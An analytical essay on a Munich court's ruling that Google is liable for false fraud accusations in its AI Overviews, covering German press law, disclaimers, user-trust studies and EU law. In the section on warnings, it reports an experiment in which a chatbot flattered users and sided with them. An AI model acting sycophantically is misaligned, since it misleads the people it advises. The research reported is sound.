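Glyn Moody objects more generally in Techdirt that nobody can ensure AI answers are always correct, so Google might have to remove AI Overviews in Germany. He argues that chatbots would be worse off because the generated answer is usually the whole service, and that some companies might withdraw from countries that follow the Munich ruling. Moody is right that errors are unavoidable, but newspapers cannot avoid all errors either, and courts still order them to stop repeating false claims. His point about chatbots is stronger. The BGH protected search engines in 2018 partly because a general duty to check would endanger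 a business model that the law approves of and society wants. Google can drop its overviews and still have a search engine, as the Munich court stressed, but a chatbot company would usually have no service left without generated answers.

The court was also not entirely consistent about how far the text was Google's. It held Google responsible as the speaker of the overviews but gave it less than a speaker's usual protection. When it weighed Google's freedom of expression against the publishers' rights, it gave Google's side less weight because an algorithm had produced the opinions, which therefore did not express any person's conviction (Rn. 63). The two positions can be reconciled, since a company can be responsible for a text that expresses nobody's beliefs. But Google could reasonably raise this on appeal, because the court relied on the absence of a human author only where it counted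 against Google.

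## What the court said about warnings and checking the sources

Google also argued that reasonable users can see from the links that an overview summarises other people's web pages, and that Google therefore visibly takes no responsibility for the content and does not adopt it (LG München I, Rn. 43). At the hearing, its lawyers added that users can follow the links to check whether the pages and the overview agree. They said users generally know they need to do this, because nobody should blindly trust AI-generated information.

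As far as the judgment records, Google pointed to the links and to common knowledge about AI, but not to any disclaimer it had shown to people who searched for Verlagshaus24.

### The court's replies

The court first replied that the overview went beyond its sources. A reader who took the links to mean that someone else had alleged the ties to a dubious firm would have been wrong.

The court held that speakers are not, as a rule, released from liability for a statement because it could be disproved through further research. It was prepared to assume, as Google argued, that users can compare the overview with the linked pages and know that they should. The Decoder translates the German word "regelmäßig" in this passage as "regularly", which makes it sound as if the chance to check only sometimes fails to release the speaker. In German legal writing, the word usually means "as a rule". The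 court left room for exceptions but did not name one.

It is hard to see how the rule could be different. German courts define a statement of fact as one that evidence can prove or disprove (Rn. 53), so a defence that readers could have checked the claim would apply to practically every false statement of fact. If a newspaper wrongly reports that a joinery is insolvent and customers hire someone else as a result, the newspaper cannot defend itself by pointing out that they could have looked in the insolvency register.

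The court then compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, which German courts may judge without the article inside if readers can understand it on its own. It found that the overview could also be understood on its own because it made a complete statement. Nothing in the text indicated that it could have other meanings or be unreliable, so users generally had no reason to check it.

This finding seems to conflict with the assumption that users know they must check AI answers. The two are consistent only if people can know that AI makes mistakes without having a reason to doubt a particular answer, which is plausible. Most people know that newspapers make mistakes, for example, but they don't call the town hall to check a report that the swimming pool has closed. The court cited no evidence of how people use overviews, though researchers have studied it.

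The first overview contained some cautious language. The screenshot in LG München I shows that it called the scam "mutmaßlich" (suspected) and advised readers to look at customer reviews and forums to form their own view. But this advice was about checking the shop, not the overview, and the next sentence urged readers to be extremely careful because this was a well-known scam.

Finally, the court used Google's own claims about the feature's usefulness against it. The court reasoned that much of that benefit would disappear if everyone regarded overviews as unreliable and had to check all the links anyway. This reply is less convincing, because a product's usefulness does not determine how readers understand a sentence in it, and a summary can save time even for someone who checks the one or two claims that matter.

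The court could have made a better argument from the same premise, that readers have little reason to check an accusation of fraud. Someone who wants a magazine and reads that the shop runs a scam can easily buy it elsewhere. The shop then loses the sale over a claim that only the reader was in a position to check.

### The front-page reader

The court cited two decisions about front pages, one by the Federal Constitutional Court in 1998 and one by the Higher Regional Court of Munich in 2014. It also cited two decisions about teasers, the short texts on a website or in an app that lead to a full article.

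The 1998 case concerned a magazine that had announced invented wedding plans for Princess Caroline of Monaco on its front page. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, which tracks media law for the Council of Europe, the ruling confirmed that a magazine must print a retraction on its front page in certain cases.

OLG München's *Fehlendes berechtigtes Interesse für Gegendarstellungsanspruch* (2024), a later decision by the Higher Regional Court, explains the reasoning. Tabloids use front-page headlines to sell copies, and many people, known in German law as front-page readers (Titelseitenleser) or kiosk readers, read only the headline at the newsstand. If the front page makes a factual claim that they can understand without the article, the person concerned can challenge it whatever the article says. Suppose a tabloid's front page reads "Mayor took bribes", and the article on page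 seven explains that a court acquitted the mayor years ago. People who read only the headline would not learn about the acquittal.

The rule has limits, and the Munich court has misjudged them before. In 2023 the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a national daily, printed a full-page article about a tennis player. The summary under the headline said that prosecutors had issued him a penalty order, which punishes minor offences without a trial. Only a court can issue such an order, as the article made clear a few sentences later.

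The player demanded that the paper print his reply. In *Gegendarstellung wegen unwahrer Tatsachenbehauptung im Artikelvorspann* (2023), LG München I granted an injunction and judged the highlighted summary without the rest of the article. It confirmed its decision two weeks later in *Begründeter Gegendarstellungsanspruch* (2023). Both case numbers begin with 26 O, like that of the Google case, which suggests that the same chamber decided all three.

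The Higher Regional Court overturned them. It held that the average reader of this newspaper does not stop at the summary, and that even headlines generally need to be read in context. Reading a headline in isolation is justified mainly for tabloids and gossip magazines.

Google could use the decision in the tennis player's case on appeal. Unlike a passer-by at a newsstand, someone who searches for a company's name and the word "scam" is already interested in the subject and has the links in front of them. But two differences between the cases matter more. The newspaper printed the correct information on the same page, whereas a Google user has to open other people's websites. The newspaper's readers would also find the truth if they read on. A Google user who opened the law firm's article would find no mention of Verlagshaus24 and might assume that the connection was explained somewhere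 else.

The tennis player also wanted a different remedy. When someone demands a right of reply and the text is ambiguous, courts choose the reading that favours the newspaper. They are stricter when someone wants an order to stop publication, which they can grant if a significant part of the audience reads the text in a way that would make it unlawful and that reading is not far-fetched. Google could therefore still be liable even if the overview also had an innocent reading.

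### The notices on the results page

According to the judgment, users in Germany in early 2026 saw the heading "Übersicht mit KI" ("Overview with AI"), the link symbols and the three dots. The court calls the heading a "Hinweis", the usual German word for a notice (Rn. 3), but finds that the overview contained no "Hinweis" of unreliability (Rn. 43). The court evidently did not regard the AI label as a warning about the text's quality.

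The screenshots in the judgment show no warning either, but they may be incomplete. The screenshot of the second overview ends after a list of typical scams, before the advice to victims that the court describes at Rn. 34, so a warning at the very bottom could be missing too.

LG Berlin II dealt with the same feature in a case that began on 26 January 2026, the day of the second Munich search. Its judgment describes the text, the links and a box of source pages that appeared to the right of the overview on a computer and below it on a phone. Google argued that users know from the link symbols, the boxes and the ordinary search results below that the information is AI-generated. Again, the judgment mentions no warning.

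Google probably showed no warning next to its German overviews, or one too inconspicuous to help. Its lawyers would have had good reason to bring up a clear warning in both cases. This is not certain, because judgments do not repeat everything lawyers submit, and the wording of the box behind the three dots is unknown.

### The ruling and the headlines

Several reports nevertheless describe a ruling about a disclaimer. Security Management's *Court Holds Google Liable for Incorrect AI Answers* (2026), relying on other media, reports that the court found a disclaimer cautioning users to verify the information independently to be insufficient. No such disclaimer appears in the judgment. Most likely, someone mistook Google's argument that users know they should check the information for a notice telling them to check it.

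PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* (2026) reports, under the heading "Why the disclaimer was not enough", that Google argued the AI label should alert users to possible mistakes. In the judgment, Google bases this argument on the links and users' general knowledge, as PPC Land partly reports in an earlier passage. The Decoder's account is closer to the judgment, since it describes the defence as "users can check for themselves". It also notes that Google repeated the point after the ruling, saying that people can "dig deeper and verify".

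The court found no warning in the overview, so it did not have to decide whether a prominent one would have helped Google. It rejected only the idea that Google is not liable because readers can check the sources and know they should.

Still, many ordinary disclaimers may not prevent liability. The court assumed for the sake of argument that users already know not to trust AI blindly, and it ruled against Google anyway. A notice that only reminds users of this would add little to what the court had already assumed.

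### Four versions of the disputed sentence

Suppose an overview says "Verlagshaus24 is connected to Firm X, which is known for subscription traps", and no web page reports such a connection. Whether a notice helps Google depends mainly on whether it changes how readers understand the sentence. According to Rn. 51, courts determine the meaning from the wording, the surrounding text and the circumstances the audience could recognise. Showing that it took care to warn people does not help Google, because a court can order it to stop even if it was not at fault.

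If an overview carries no notice, the case is essentially the one the court decided, and Google is liable. The standard is how a reasonable reader would understand the statement, so the result could change if such readers came to treat every overview as a guess. The court did not think this had happened by May 2026.

Suppose Google added a line below the text: "AI answers may contain mistakes. Check important information." The court could no longer find that the overview gave no hint of unreliability, and Google could cite the tennis player's case, in which text further down the page counted as context. But that text gave readers the correct fact, whereas the general notice would leave them with a false claim about Verlagshaus24 without identifying it as doubtful. Similarly, a newspaper could not freely print false accusations just because every page ended with a reminder that journalists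 make mistakes.

Google would therefore probably still lose in Munich, although a US court has given general disclaimers more weight. The outcome would be less clear with a much more prominent warning, such as a line above the opening "Yes" stating that a machine wrote the answer and nobody has checked it. Readers might then treat the answer as something to verify rather than an established fact. The court's remark about usefulness suggests it would have been sceptical, since Google can hardly promote its answers while disowning them.

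A notice behind a menu would help least. The court knew about the three dots and the box behind them, and it still found no hint of unreliability in the overview. If the box contained a warning, the court has in effect already treated a hidden warning as insufficient. If it didn't, the rest of the court's reasoning still leads to the same result. The court does not expect people to open a magazine, so it is unlikely to expect them to open a menu, and readers who don't open the menu won't see a warning behind it.

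The fourth version, "It is unconfirmed whether Verlagshaus24 is connected to Firm X," addresses the disputed claim directly, and German law recognises such distancing. The Higher Regional Court of Munich (OLG München) applied the rules a month after the Google ruling, in *Unzulässige Wiedergabe ungeprüfter Zitate aus früheren Zeitungsberichten* (2026). A website had published a column about a former national goalkeeper, based on newspaper reports from about thirty years earlier. The column quoted a team-mate who had reportedly complained in tears that the goalkeeper had insulted and threatened him. The publisher argued that it had only repeated what the papers wrote at the time.

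The lower court had accepted that the column only reported what the team-mate had said. The appeal court disagreed and banned most of the disputed passages. A publisher adopts someone else's statement if it identifies with the statement and makes it part of its own line of thought. Failing to distance itself from the statement does not always amount to adoption. For example, a newspaper that prints an interview does not automatically adopt what the interviewee says. But the column promised "terrible truths" and called one magazine's description essentially accurate, and naming some of its sources did not outweigh that.

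An older case also shows that attribution offers little protection. Bundesgerichtshof (1994) concerned false magazine stories that Princess Caroline planned to remarry. One of the texts credited the news of a September wedding to another publication, *Ici Paris*. The Munich appeal judges cited the case to support their finding that the column had passed on other papers' claims as its own.

The judges also gave an example of wording that would have distanced the column from the accusation. It could have said that, according to press reports from the time, the team-mate had made the accusation, and that it was not known whether those reports were accurate. The judges considered it reasonable to expect the press to say so when it has no knowledge of its own and is only quoting unconfirmed reports.

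If a forum post had claimed the connection, an overview could use the same formula: "One forum post claims that Verlagshaus24 is connected to Firm X. No other source confirms this." Readers would probably see that as the forum user's claim, and Google would have a much better case. It might still lose, because German law also restricts spreading other people's accusations, and the Munich order covers both making and spreading the claims. The press must normally ask the person concerned for comment before reporting a damaging suspicion. No court has yet decided whether a system that writes its answer in seconds must meet a similar requirement.

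In the actual case, the linked pages included no such post. Calling the connection "unconfirmed" would suggest that somebody had alleged it, which would itself be misleading if nobody had. The appeal court took a similar approach to the claim that the goalkeeper's team-mate had made the accusation. It treated this claim as a statement of fact that the publisher had to prove, and old newspaper articles did not prove it.

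The Munich court accepted in principle that a conclusion readers recognise as conjecture usually counts as an opinion (Rn. 55). But it also banned opinions in this case because the facts behind them were untrue. The order even forbids the second overview's weaker claim that there were "indications" of scams.

The later overviews included a warning not to confuse the publishers' business with the dubious firm, and the publishers did not ask the court to ban those overviews. This specific warning avoided a dispute because it gave readers the correct information. To mark a connection as unconfirmed, Google's system would first have to detect that none of its sources supports it, and it could then leave the connection out.

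## Whether readers notice warnings and check sources

Google told the Munich court that users know they must check AI-generated answers. The court replied that these overviews gave users no reason to check. Researchers have since tracked what people click, tested warnings in experiments and asked people how much they trust AI. Most of this work comes from the United States, and none of the studies described here tested how readers respond to an accusation against a company, so it is only indirect evidence for the Munich dispute.

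### How often people open the sources

The best evidence on clicking is Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). The US research institute followed 900 adults who agreed to install an app that recorded the web addresses they visited. The participants made 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025. The researchers repeated every search in April and found that 18% produced an AI Overview. They then looked at what each person had done after the original search.

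When a search page had an AI overview, people clicked on a source cited in the overview in 1% of visits. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview. They left the browser altogether after 26% of visits to pages with an overview and 16% of visits to pages without one.

The true click rate for cited sources may be somewhat higher than 1%. The researchers counted only the first three links in each overview, and some links may have changed between March and April. The app also recorded only visits to pages, so it missed anyone who opened the box of sources, read the previews and stayed on Google. But even if the rate were three times as high, users would not click a cited source in 97% of visits.

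Thubron reports in *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%* that Google has long contended that overviews do not take clicks away from websites. The Pew comparison cannot refute this on its own, because people who get an overview may be asking different kinds of questions. Of the searches that began with a question word, 60% produced an overview, and someone who asks when a film came out may need only the date. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the Pew data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* and found that the differences remained after they controlled for the wording of the query and each person's habits, though they make no causal claim. This dispute matters little for the Munich case because it is about traffic to websites, and the 1% figure doesn't depend on a comparison with pages without overviews.

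There is little later research on clicks. *AI Overviews in Academic Search* (2026), a laboratory study of an academic search engine, found that its 30 participants clicked on an average of 3.83 results with AI summaries and 4.67 without. Participants varied so much that this difference could easily be due to chance. They rarely expanded a summary beyond its first four lines.

### Why not clicking is not the same as believing

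Someone who does not click may believe the overview, but may also have ignored it, distrusted it or checked it elsewhere. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI chatbots at least once a month for *When Should I Trust This?*. The most common ways of checking an answer included looking for more information online, finding out what other internet users had said and reviewing the AI's own sources. A person who doubted the Munich overview might have searched for customer reviews of Verlagshaus24, which Pew's method would have recorded as another Google search.

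A click is not a reliable sign of doubt either. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), 4,927 US adults saw text from real AI Overviews on nine questions, such as how often adults need vaccines and whether gun control reduces crime. Participants with more trust in the answers clicked on more links and spent less time on the answers. Some people presumably click because they like what they have read and want more.

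Users can compare an overview with its sources, as Google's lawyers said, but the click data show that hardly anyone does, so the links seldom act as a correction. A court cannot use the same data to determine how many people believe an overview.

### What warnings change

Some evidence suggests that a bare AI label, like the heading on the Munich overviews, makes people more cautious. Li and Aral presented the same text to some participants as AI-generated and to others as ordinary search results, and on average people trusted it less when they thought AI had written it. This was one of their less robust findings, because its statistical significance changed when they checked it with a second method.

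A newer experiment found no such effect. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people talked to a chatbot about a real personal conflict, and the chatbot tended to flatter them and take their side. Some saw no label, while others saw one of three banners that stayed above the chat throughout: a basic notice that this was AI, a warning that the AI was sycophantic, or a warning that also described the effects of sycophancy.

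The basic notice had no measurable effect. On every question about how participants saw the chatbot, the difference from having no label was below 0.08 standard deviations, where 0.2 conventionally counts as a small effect. The two explicit warnings made people see the chatbot as less objective, and the stronger one lowered their opinion of its answers by 0.14 standard deviations. But the warnings had little effect on how much the chatbot's advice influenced people.

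That experiment concerned advice about relationships, where there is often no correct answer. Warren and colleagues tested factual answers in an experiment with 5,151 US adults who used AI regularly. Each participant saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. In half of the conditions, the answer was wrong. In one wrong answer, the chatbot told the owner of a snake plant to water it every day, and in another it gave a starting dose five times too high for a blood pressure drug. Some participants saw an indicator of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage or a sentence in the answer itself.

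Participants rated the accuracy of answers marked as high-confidence at 3.77 out of 5 and those marked as low-confidence at 3.62. The gap is about a sixth of a standard deviation. It was much the same for right and wrong answers, so a low-confidence marking cost correct answers about as much credibility as incorrect ones. (Several of the researchers worked at Meta, which sells a chatbot of its own, though it is hard to see which result would have suited the company.)

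One warning sentence in the chatbot's answers said that few sources listed the same instructions and told the reader to double-check. This is fairly close to "No other source confirms this", wording that might help Google under German law, yet the analysis found no sign that it worked better than a plain label. But the comparison is limited because the chatbot gave its instructions as fact before expressing doubt. The experiment did not test answers that express doubt from the start, such as an overview beginning "It is unconfirmed whether", which would never state the connection as fact.

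The most favourable result for disclaimers comes from a 400-person experiment in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024). Participants answered two difficult logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw good or bad advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again. A bonus for correct answers gave them a reason to think about the advice.

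The researchers compared plain advice with three alternatives: a fixed disclaimer encouraging people to verify the answer, highlighting of uncertain words, and hints in place of a direct answer. These measures reduced reliance on bad advice, but generally also on good advice. Only the disclaimer made people better at following the AI when it was right and themselves when it was wrong, and only on the logic questions. A simple warning can therefore work in some conditions, but these participants had already worked out their own answers and could compare them with the AI's. Someone who has just typed in a shop's name usually has no answer of their own to compare with the AI's.

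In Li and Aral's experiment, uncertainty highlighting lowered trust even when the colours marked some passages as certain and others as uncertain. Google's own explanation of how AI Overviews work, which describes the technology's pros and cons, made no difference to trust on average, but increased it among people who had never used generative AI. An explanation of this kind in the box behind the three dots would therefore probably not make new users more careful, even if they opened the box.

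A warning's position on the page may matter less than one would expect. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) found no significant difference between small, bold and top-of-page disclaimers, but with only 52 participants, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

Links can work against a warning. In Li and Aral's experiment, adding references increased trust in the AI answer, even when the references were broken or invented, and by just as much. However, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites an earlier study in which sources made people less likely to rely on wrong answers. The two findings are compatible if sources help the people who read them and reassure the people who don't. On the Pew figures, the second group is much larger, so rather than distancing Google from the text, the links may give many readers a reason to believe it.

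### What people know about AI errors

Google's claim that users know AI can be wrong has good support. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. The team came from Google and the research arm of the Ad Council, a US non-profit that runs public information campaigns. Of the respondents, 70% said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% said it never does. The paper also cites a Pew survey in which 46% of people who had seen AI summaries in search results did not trust them.

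Of the 890 people who gave usable answers to the survey's open question about checking AI results, 75% said they checked at least some of the time, and 13% said they always did. In Warren and colleagues' survey of chatbot users, about 95% said they sometimes checked, but only 14 people out of 1,000 said they always did.

These answers and the 1% click rate measure different things, so both can be accurate. If everyone opened a cited source for one overview in a hundred, the click rate would be 1%, and everyone could truthfully say that they sometimes check. The surveys also covered chatbots and other AI tools, which people may use for more important work than a quick search.

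People probably also overstate how diligent they are. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), a small study in which novices made charts with ChatGPT, eight participants voiced doubts about its output, but participants rarely verified it. Some of the people questioned for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) did not even know that AI invents facts until the researchers showed them an example.

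People's reasons for not checking lend some support to the court's point that overviews would be less useful if readers had to check every link. One of Kelley and colleagues' respondents wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." Another thought that having to check seemed to defeat the purpose of AI. About 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know, which is sensible but misses errors that seem plausible to them.

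Experience with a chatbot does not necessarily make people better at spotting its errors. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which people discussed difficult reasoning questions with a chatbot. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a chatbot that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time, compared with 67% for one that had always been right. Without this feedback, the chatbot that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time and the one that had always been right 38%, so participants did not trust the reliable chatbot more.

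The chatbots were arguing for a position on questions that many people get wrong anyway, so the percentages are not evidence about overviews. Feedback probably plays the same role with overviews. A customer who avoids a shop because of a false overview will probably never find out it was wrong.

Kelley and colleagues also asked people to highlight phrases they liked or disliked in sample notices. "Verify the results" received about four positive marks for every negative one, while "AI can make mistakes" received about 1.5. The team advises companies to avoid vague, repeated warnings and to tell users how to check. The survey measured which wording people liked and did not test whether that wording makes anyone check more.

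### The reasonable average reader

LG München I used two versions of the standard: a "reasonable average user" for the adoption of content (Rn. 31) and an "unbiased and reasonable" audience for the meaning of a statement (Rn. 51). Researchers can measure what average users do, but deciding what a reasonable user would do is partly a judgement about how much care the law should expect. If people open a cited source in one visit out of a hundred, a court could conclude either that reasonable people don't open them or that nearly everyone is careless. The first conclusion seems better, because a standard that almost nobody meets would not protect companies from the effect of false statements on actual readers.

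Google was right that most people know AI makes mistakes, and its lawyers could cite the company's own survey on appeal. The court's view that readers had no particular reason to check these overviews is also plausible. Warren and colleagues' participants rated wrong answers almost as accurate as correct ones (3.63 versus 3.78), which suggests that people can tell little about an answer's accuracy from the text alone. An accusation of fraud might prompt more checking than a tip about house plants, since 39% of the people in their survey said that high stakes lead them to double-check, but a reader who only wants a magazine has little at stake.

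A court has to assess what readers understand a text to say, which is not quite the same as whether they trust it. Two people who read that Verlagshaus24 is connected to a dubious firm can understand the same accusation even if only one believes it. None of these experiments asked participants what they thought the text asserted or who they thought was asserting it. A more useful study would show German users the Munich overview with different notices, then ask them both questions and whether they would still order from the shop.

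Even that study would need to include more than an average, because a court can order a statement to be stopped if a significant part of the audience understands it in a way that makes it unlawful. About a fifth of Kelley and colleagues' respondents thought that generative AI rarely or never makes mistakes, and a general warning may do little to stop them from reading an overview as fact.

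## Why EU exemptions and the notice rule did not protect Google

EU law exempts some internet services from liability for what other people post, and German case law lets a search engine wait for a complaint before it acts. The court refused Google both protections, mainly because it found that the overview was Google's own statement. It also gave reasons that might hold up without that finding.

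### The host privilege

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online intermediaries, services that transmit or store what other people provide. Under Article 6, which lawyers call the host privilege, a service that stores information at a user's request is not liable for illegal content that it does not actually know about, or that it removes quickly once it does (Council of the European Union, 2022). For example, the owner of a web forum need not pay damages for a libel in a thread if the owner first learns of it from a complaint and then deletes it promptly.

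The publishers themselves raised the exemptions, arguing that they did not apply. The court agreed in a single sentence, holding that Google could not rely on Article 6 because it did not act only as a host (Rn. 47). The wording of the DSA supports this. Article 6 covers information that a user of the service provides, and recital 18, an explanatory paragraph at the start of the law, excludes information that comes from the service itself. Even if the owners of the linked websites count as users of Google's service, none of them had provided the claim about ties to dubious firms.

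The DSA covers search engines, and its definition lets them return results "in any format", which could include a written answer. But under recital 28, a search engine benefits from the exemptions only as far as its service amounts to transmission, temporary copying or hosting. *Integration von KI-Anwendungen in Suchmaschinen* (Oster and Busch, 2026), a legal opinion for Germany's media regulators, concludes that Google Search remains a search engine when it adds overviews, but that AI answers are normally the operator's own content and fall outside the wording of the exemptions. The EU adopted the DSA in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so legislators did not have such answers in mind.

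Oster and Busch also set out an argument that could help Google. In its autocomplete judgment, the BGH called the suggestions Google's own content but in effect treated Google like a host. A court could do the same for AI answers by applying Article 6 by analogy. The court would have to explain why the exemption should cover text that no user provided and a service that is not really hosting. According to the opinion, only the EU's Court of Justice could settle this definitively.

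Even this analogy might not have protected Google in Munich. Article 6(4) leaves national courts free to order a service to end or prevent an infringement, even if the service is a host that meets every condition of the exemption. The Munich court relied on this provision to hold that the DSA did not displace the publishers' claim (Rn. 28). The exemption would matter more in a claim for damages, which the publishers did not bring.

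Article 8 of the DSA bars courts from imposing a general duty on intermediaries to monitor the information they transmit or store, though recital 30 allows monitoring duties in a specific case. An order to stop making particular accusations against two companies is specific. A duty to check every overview in advance would be much harder to reconcile with Article 8, but only if overviews count as other people's information.

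### Data protection, the AI Act and labels

EU data protection law generally takes precedence over national law, but the publishers could not rely on it because they are companies (Rn. 25). Their managing director could have relied on it if the overview had accused the director by name.

The court also held that the EU's AI Act did not displace the publishers' claim. The parts of the Act that already applied in May 2026 only let people complain to a supervisory authority, in addition to the remedies they already had (Rn. 26).

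Since then, the transparency duties in Article 50 of the Act have all begun to apply. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to tell people when they are dealing directly with an AI system, and anyone who uses AI to make deepfakes has had to disclose it. Providers must also mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable way. Lewis Silkin explains in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) that an amending law gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add this marking. AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, points out in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the extension did not cover the other duties.

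AI Overviews are generated text, so Google probably has to add the machine-readable mark, but people reading the results page won't see it. The visible labels are mainly meant for content that looks authentic but is not (Constantin, 2026, *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules*). A separate rule covers AI-written texts that inform the public about matters of public interest. Oster and Busch consider this rule badly drafted and want the EU to clarify what it means for AI search engines.

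Labelling a text as AI-generated does not make a false statement in it lawful. Under Recital 137 of the AI Act, compliance with the transparency duties should not be taken as a sign that the output is lawful. The Munich overviews already had an AI label, and the court banned the statements anyway. A label can matter only indirectly, as part of the context in which readers understand a text. Oster and Busch would treat an answer as someone else's content if users can clearly see that it only reproduces other people's words, for example in a marked quotation. An AI label does not show this because it identifies no other author.

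According to the opinion, an operator that has visibly adopted someone else's content also cannot escape liability by declaring in its terms of use that it does not want to adopt it.

Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's commentary, finds some support for Google in the EU's code of practice on the transparency of AI-generated content. The code relies on transparency and risk management and does not treat providers as having authored everything their models produce. This support is weak because the drafters of a transparency code did not need to decide who is liable for defamation. The firm also notes that the code is not binding legislation and does not support complete immunity.

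### Google's fallback argument

As a fallback, Google argued that the publishers' complaint had not revealed an obvious infringement (Rn. 15). It said it could not know whether the publishers had ties to the other firms, and that the complaint did not explain why the remaining accusations were false. Google also argued that it had met any duty to check, because the text had since changed (Rn. 17).

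The court conceded that a duty to check might arise only after a complaint (Rn. 45). It did not have to decide this, because it was undisputed that the publishers had complained twice.

The court refused to limit Google's liability to obvious infringements because Google can compare an overview with its sources without contacting the website owners. It found that Google had not made this comparison even after the publishers complained.

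The comparison would have been simple for the supposed ties, since none of the linked pages mentioned them. It would have shown that Google had no basis for claiming the ties, though not that they did not exist. Google therefore had a point when it said that it could not know, but without a basis for the claim, it should have stopped making it without first asking for proof that it was false.

The check works less well for accusations that may have come from customer reviews, because finding the review would not have told Google whether the customer was telling the truth. The court did not distinguish between these two kinds of accusation when it discussed the duty to check.

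The court did not discuss a possible middle course in the DSA. Under Article 16(3), a complaint gives a host knowledge of illegal content if a diligent host could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". A complaint about the supposed ties would probably meet this test, since reading the linked pages for a few minutes would have exposed the mistake. A complaint about the claim that the publishers could not be reached by phone probably would not meet it unless the complaint included evidence.

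Grünecker thinks the duty to check after a complaint may matter more to search engines than the question of authorship, because it could force them to handle complaints more thoroughly. Grünecker reads the judgment as imposing this duty without general monitoring. However, the court went further two paragraphs later and denied Google the protection of notice and takedown altogether (Rn. 47). The court's main position is that Google is liable without any notice, and it included the passage on complaints as alternative reasoning in case that is wrong. Grünecker may still be right about the practical effect, since a company can organise proper checks of complaints but cannot prevent every error.

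### The protection gap

With ordinary search results, someone who cannot make the search engine act can still sue the author of the page. The Munich publishers had no author to sue for the claim about the ties, and they could not reasonably have asked the law firm to withdraw its article about a different business. The court reasoned that if Google had to act only on obvious infringements, people would have no adequate protection against statements that turn out to be unlawful only after a closer look (Rn. 46).

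This is a good argument against limiting liability to obvious infringements, but it does not show that Google should be liable before anyone complains. A duty to examine every complaint properly would solve most of this problem. If the publishers complained, Google would have to compare the overview with its sources and remove anything the sources did not support. The publishers might still lose customers before they discovered the overview, but an order to stop would not make up for those losses either, because it applies only to the future.

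The gap is also much smaller for accusations that have a source. The publishers could ask a review site to remove a false review, and the site must respond to complaints about unlawful content. This process may be slow, and the reviewer may be anonymous, but victims of defamatory pages in ordinary search results face the same difficulties.

### The over-removal objection

Grünecker warns that treating every AI answer as the operator's own statement could lead to "overly restrictive content moderation". Google risks a court order and a penalty if it keeps a disputed sentence but loses almost nothing by deleting it, so it may delete accurate warnings as well as false ones.

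Suppose an overview correctly repeats the warning in the law firm's article, and the company the article actually warned about complains. Comparing the two texts would show that the article supports the overview. But the company could insist that the article is wrong, and in court Google might have to show that the accusation is plausibly true. Google might prefer to delete the text, and the company's next customer would then see no warning in the overview.

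The objection is therefore serious for accusations that have a source, but weak for claims that appear on none of the linked pages, since Google should not be making them. Deleting an overview also does less harm than removing a search result, because the law firm's article would stay online and Google could still link to it. However, some people would not see the warning, since many users read an overview without opening any page.

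The court rejected Google's more drastic claim, that liability would make AI search impossible, because Google had not substantiated it (Rn. 44). A sworn declaration from an engineer might have helped, for example by setting out the cost of comparing overviews with their sources and how often such a check would block a correct statement. Google would find it hardest to show that checking after a complaint is impossible, since it already has a complaint form and says it changed the disputed text. It would have a better case against a duty to check everything in advance, and could support that case with figures on appeal if the higher court admits new evidence.

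### If the overview were not Google's own statement

An appeal court that disagreed about authorship could uphold the order by treating Google as an indirect interferer. Article 6(4) of the DSA would still permit an order to stop, and the findings that the publishers had complained and that Google could have checked the text without contacting anyone would remain useful. But the Munich court's refusal of the host privilege and its view that Google is liable without notice would lose their basis, because both depend on the overview being Google's own. If no website had made the claim about the ties, the appeal court would also have to explain whose statement it was.

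Timing would matter much more. An indirect interferer does nothing unlawful until it neglects its duty to check, so the two January overviews would not be enough on their own. The publishers would have to rely mainly on the overview of 10 February, which appeared eight days after their complaint. The Munich court accepted a printout of that results page as evidence but analysed only the wording of the January texts. An appeal court would need to decide whether the February text repeated each accusation and whether Google had had enough time to act. Google was still asking for more information on 24 February, which would count against it.

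The appeal court would also have to extend the duty to check beyond obvious infringements, or find that this infringement was obvious. It could plausibly find that the supposed ties and the accusation about invented phone calls were obvious infringements, because the BGH counts clear cases of mistaken identity as obvious and the law firm's article was about another company. The bans on these statements would therefore probably survive. Google would have a better chance of overturning the bans on accusations that may have come from reviews, such as the failure to unlock digital content. Checking the reviews might not have shown that these accusations were false, and Google says the complaint never explained what was wrong with them.

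## Which statements were banned, what the order requires and the appeal

The court found that the overviews were Google's own statements, but it still had to examine each accusation separately because many damaging statements are lawful. The first publisher asked for a ban on ten statements and won on eight. The second won on seven of nine.

### Fact, opinion and the burden of showing the truth

Before LG München I could weigh the publishers' rights against Google's freedom of expression, it had to work out what each statement meant to a reasonable reader and whether it was fact or opinion (Rn. 51, 52).

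Many sentences mix fact ("the kitchen had mice in March") with opinion ("the food is a disgrace"). If separating the two would distort the meaning and the opinion dominates, the whole sentence counts as opinion (Rn. 55). This protects speakers, since a court that looked only at the factual part could ban much ordinary criticism. But an opinion can count as fact if it makes readers think of specific events.

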